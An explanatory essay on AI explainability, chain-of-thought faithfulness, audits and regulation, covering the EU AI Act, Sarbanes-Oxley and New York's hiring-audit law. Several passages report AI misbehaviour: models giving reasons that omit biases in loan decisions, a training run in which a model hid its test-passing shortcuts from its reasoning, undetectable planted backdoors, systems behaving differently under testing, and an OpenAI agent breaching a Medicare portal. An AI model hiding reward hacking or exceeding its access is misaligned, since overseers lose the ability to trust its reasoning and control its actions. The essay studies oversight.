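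Newer models write out reasoning before they answer, and this is a better candidate for an explanation because the model uses it. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to a scratchpad. A model can compute only so much in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in to continue. On a hard problem, the notes must include some of the computation behind the answer, but not necessarily all of it.

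In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, looking for biases that the models' written reasoning left out. For each task, they used a language model to identify attributes in 30 sample applications that might sway a decision. They then used software to produce two versions of each application, one that emphasized the attribute and one that removed it, and compared the decisions. An attribute counted as a hidden bias if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the written reasoning cited it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

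In the loan test, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some decisions by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning for one version was that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and for the other that his creditworthiness outweighed the debts.

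An applicant who read that refusal would find nothing false in it, since his debts were in the file and he could check the ratio himself. But he could not learn that the same ratio had been acceptable in the other version. The model's stated reason was plausible but did not account for the decision, much like the reasons given by Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who praised the knit of the stockings they chose when all the stockings were identical.

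The hidden effects were small, and some ran opposite to what people usually fear. In the hiring test, the hidden gender and race effects favored women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans, mostly by three to five points. Most combinations of model and attribute that did not count as hidden biases were ruled out because the model's written reasoning openly cited the attribute. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but the absence of an attribute from it proves little about whether the attribute affected the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found the omissions by running altered applications through the models. This method does not require seeing inside the models, but it requires far more access than one applicant has.

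Training can make a model's written reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning a good grade without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. During this small run, which was not part of any production model, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

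Yet signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If those signs are a fair measure, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. Google gives this as a reason not to penalize what its models write while reasoning.

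A bank could make the same mistake for commercial reasons. If customers and regulators judged it by its model's written reasoning, it would be tempted to train away any reasoning that looked bad, which would improve the letters even if the decisions got no better.

OpenAI expects models' written reasoning to become less informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports on how much models can work out without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training and some design changes increase the first ability, and later training can increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Hashim wrote after The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with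 a new design that might make its reasoning harder to monitor.

### Whom do the tools serve?

Most of these methods were designed for people who build models, and they have been the main users. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, describes a 2020 study, based on interviews with about 30 people, of 20 organizations that used explanation methods. Most used them internally, so engineers could check that a model was not relying on an accidental pattern. The most common methods explained a single result, often by scoring the importance of each factor, as the table for the refused applicant does. Participants said that explanations for the public raised privacy risks and were hard to produce quickly at sufficient quality. In a second study from the same year, 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM said that the available techniques mostly disappointed users.

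Both studies predate ChatGPT, and although the tools have changed a good deal since, the incentives probably have not. An engineer uses an attribution chart to find and fix a fault, but a refused applicant could use the same chart to support a complaint. Powell wanted explanations that work for engineers, regulators and individuals, but only the engineers can count on a company to provide them out of self-interest.

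Newman also doubts that an explanation is enough to earn trust. In 2020 students in England learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past results, which favored rich schools. Understanding the algorithm made them furious. This supports Newman's view, but trust may be the wrong goal. The students protested, and the government abandoned the grades within days. They had an advantage over borrowers, though, because they all got their results at once and could compare them.

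### Testing the results instead

If explanations are unreliable, regulators could ask for proof that a system works. A hospital, for example, can establish that a diagnostic tool finds tumors without knowing how it does so. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue for this approach, which they call validation. It means testing whether a system's results are accurate, consistent and robust, both before and after launch. They also warn that a poor explanation can itself do harm, because people trust advice more when it comes with reasons, even if the advice is wrong.

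They do not want developers to use validation as an excuse for secrecy. They think developers should still have to explain their systems when the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant, and that independent bodies should test risky systems.

Validation works better for a tumor detector than for a lending model. A biopsy can settle whether the detector was right, but a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a model gets 95 percent of 10,000 decisions right, it also gets 500 wrong, and those 500 people can't tell from the success rate that their decisions were wrong. The mortgage model that Tripathy and Buckmann examined would have passed ordinary tests of its results, although a change to its instructions could have made it discriminate. A bank would have to repeat the tests after each such change.

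When a host of The Curious Advantage asked Kleiner about AI systems that communicate in a language people cannot follow, he made a similar proposal. Since nobody can question a model in the ordinary way, he suggested measuring its output against its makers' intentions, which he thought would work whatever language the systems used. He also said that being able to question the company matters more than being able to question the system.

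Unlike testing a tumor detector, his version requires the company to disclose what it intended, because an outsider cannot otherwise measure the results against that intention. The invented bank would have to say why it set the threshold at 520. If the aim was to keep defaults under 3 percent, an examiner could check whether the bank had met it and whether a lower threshold would have worked as well.

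But a system can do what its makers intended and still do harm. Uber's engineers meant the car in Tempe to wait a second before braking, and it did. Besides checking whether a system works as intended, an outsider would need to be able to challenge the intention, using a standard the company did not choose.

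## Can audits and laws make companies explain themselves?

Kleiner thinks financial regulation offers a model for opening the closed box. He told The Curious Advantage that explainability is central to the European Union's AI Act, as it was to American financial rules such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and he called it "the same mechanism". Companies must hire auditors to examine their practices, and they must accept paying people who are supposed to be independent of them.

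### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds brought down the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Companies on American stock exchanges already needed outside auditors, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. But in 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. If Andersen quarreled with Enron's managers, it risked losing both fees.

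Companies still pay their auditors under the new law, but managers have less control over them. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor. An audit firm can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. Congress also created a public board to set auditing standards, inspect the firms and punish bad work. At larger companies, the auditor also tests internal controls, the procedures meant to catch mistakes and fraud. This testing comes closest to opening the closed box because the auditor examines how the company works, not just its figures.

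These rules don't guarantee good audits. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The overall rate is probably lower, because the inspectors pick many of the riskier audits. The public knows about these failures only because the board inspects auditors' work.

### Who checks an AI system in Europe?

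Kleiner is partly right about the AI Act's purpose. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the law by pointing out that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they struggle to tell whether it treated them unfairly. But most of the Act resembles product-safety law, with rules on testing, data quality and human supervision.

The Act has four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, carry the heaviest duties. Some other systems carry only transparency duties. For example, a company must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and must label deepfakes. Most AI falls into the lowest level, which has no special rules.

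Developers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation that covers the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. This is very close to what Powell meant by sharing the business assumptions in the code. If the imaginary bank built its own scoring model, its documentation should explain the cutoff of 520. However, the documentation is for regulators and assessors, and the refused applicant has no right to see it.

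Before selling or using a high-risk system, the developer must also establish that the system meets the rules. The type of system determines who checks this, under *Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act and the EU's amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Type of high-risk system | Who checks it first |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, public benefits, policing and most other listed uses | The developer itself |
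| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | An outside body, unless the developer has fully applied official standards and chooses to check the system itself |
| Safety parts of products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, sometimes the manufacturer itself |

So Kleiner's comparison with finance fails for the decisions that concern him most. A company selling software that rejects job applicants can examine its own product and declare it compliant. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to these uses if it finds that self-assessment works badly and that there are enough qualified assessors. The comparison fits biometric systems better, since the developer usually picks and pays the outside body, which must be independent of the developer.

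The Act is stronger once a system is in use. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office new powers over some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the same corporate group and those inside very large online platforms. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. They can also order the company to give access to its system and explain it, and can appoint independent auditors to help. A company that refuses could face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. Kleiner said that being able to question the company matters most. These powers let the Office do that, although the public will see only its published decisions.

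Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them to hiring, credit and similar uses from August 2, 2026, but the amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including most transparency duties |
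| December 2, 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for hiring, credit, policing and the other listed uses |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The EU blamed delays in setting technical standards and appointing national supervisors. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated that month. Member states should have named their supervisors by August 2025. Several still had not when the amendments passed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

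### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act gave people no right to an explanation, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society. Article 86 of the final version does. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if an organization uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects her and that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must tell her what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

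The start date of this right is unclear. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so formally it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring and credit systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a company would have a good argument for refusing to explain its decisions.

The EU AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly. On a plain reading, a bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could go on refusing people after that date without owing them an explanation under Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

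Since 2018, an older EU law on privacy, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to AlgoSoc, Article 86 mainly adds coverage of decisions in which a human takes part. The GDPR right applies to decisions made by software alone, or to scores that a lender relies on heavily, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions by an official who considers the system's output and then makes up her own mind.

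### The right to know and the right to compete

Powell and Kleiner see a conflict between the public's right to know how a system works and a company's right to compete. Powell told CXOTalk that European law puts more weight on human rights and American law on property rights. In 2025 the EU's highest court had to consider both kinds of rights in a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) notes that the contract would have cost her €10 a month. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The city of Vienna was supposed to enforce that finding but declined to. She challenged the city, and in *CK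 v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what exactly Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The explanation must let her understand the decision and challenge it. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would do, because she could not follow either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

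The words "actually applied" matter for lenders that use language models. Arcuschin and colleagues found models giving reasons that did not account for their decisions. A lender that forwarded such reasons would describe a procedure it had not followed.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would endanger a trade secret. The Court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must instead take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides (MLex, 2025). The company has to show that body the disputed material, even if the customer never sees it.

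Companies are right that explanations can reveal how their models work. Suppose the imaginary bank writes to tell each refused applicant what income would have been enough. The applicant with two missed payments and three years of credit history would learn that she needed about $57,000. Because the bank uses only three factors, a competitor could work out its whole lending rule from three such letters to people with suitably different records. Working out a real model with dozens of interacting factors would take far more letters.

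Letting a judge see the secret is a sensible compromise, and it shifts some of the burden onto the company, as O'Neil wanted. But it is slow. The Vienna court sent its questions in February 2022 and got its answers three years later, over a contract worth €120 a year. The customer is also at a disadvantage if she has to argue about a document that only the judge and the other side have read. Few people will go to this much trouble, so the ruling will probably do most good if it leads companies to change their standard letters. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC asks for the same standard under Article 86, that people must be able to use what they learn to challenge the decision.

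### New York's audits of hiring tools

American lenders must give refused borrowers specific reasons, but no general federal law gives rejected job applicants the same right. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

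The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the auditor divides 40 by 50 and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.8 for women. Auditors calculate these ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws. The audit doesn't show what caused the gap or why the tool rejected a particular candidate.

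Few employers published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about hiring tools. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment and lets each employer decide whether its tool does that. When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it has no such tool, has one it considers exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

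New York City did little to check whether companies complied. The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in about two years, and when the auditors made test calls to its complaint line, operators misdirected three quarters of them.

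New York's Local Law 144 copied the independent auditor from finance but left out most of what makes a financial audit matter. A company can decide for itself that it needs no audit, which a listed company can't do, and there is no public board to check the auditors' work, as there is for financial audits.

### What an auditor can learn by asking questions

Companies often prefer to let auditors submit inputs to a system and record the outputs without seeing the model, its training data or any internal documents. An auditor can still learn a good deal by running the same loan application twice with one fact changed, measuring error rates for different groups, and searching for questions that make a chatbot give dangerous answers.

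An auditor can only find the problems she tests for. If she tries 1,000 realistic loan applications and finds no errors, she can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 0.3 percent. A lender that makes a million decisions a year could still get as many as 3,000 wrong. If the errors occur only with some unusual combination of facts, she may never test it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that someone training a model can plant a secret trigger that no practical amount of querying will reveal.

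A company might also behave well only while somebody is testing it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, without reading the software. Their success is encouraging for outside testers, but it took Volkswagen's admission in 2015 to establish that the cheating was deliberate. The researchers also tested the same cars that customers drove, whereas an auditor who queries an AI system through a special account can't be sure that customers get the same version.

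Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), want auditors to have two further kinds of access. Access to the model itself lets them search for failures more efficiently, retrain the model to reveal behavior that earlier training suppressed but did not remove, and study its internal workings. Tripathy and Buckmann needed this access to find the suppressed racial difference in their mortgage model. Access to documents, data and the company's own test results lets auditors learn what the developers knew and why they made their choices.

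For Powell and Kleiner's purposes, the documents are probably more useful than queries. Queries would not have revealed why Uber's engineers built a one-second pause into the car in Tempe, but a design file or an interview could have. Companies worry that wider access would leak their secrets. Financial auditors address the same worry by working under confidentiality rules, often at the client's offices, and AI auditors could do the same.

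### The companies that build the largest models

The developers of general-purpose models disclose less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their data, models and effects on users. The average fell to about 41, from 58 the year before, but the researchers also revised their criteria. IBM scored 95. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The scores don't show whose models are safest. IBM's result suggests that a commercial developer can disclose a lot and stay in business, though IBM competes less directly with the makers of popular chatbots.

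Companies can also be slow to reveal what has gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so for about three months the officials responsible for the portal could not ask OpenAI what its agent had done. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

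Reporting laws may not catch such cases. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. But the law's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a minor breach of a foreign website could easily fall outside it.

Some members of the US Congress want the government to inspect AI companies itself. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the news site Transformer compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would not depend on those companies for their fees, which would remove a conflict of interest that Sarbanes-Oxley only reduced.

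Another risk is that evaluators working inside a company will come to see things its way. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what supervisors had missed before the financial crisis, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Evaluators would probably need some of the protections auditors have, such as regular rotation and limits on taking jobs with the companies they examine.

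None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
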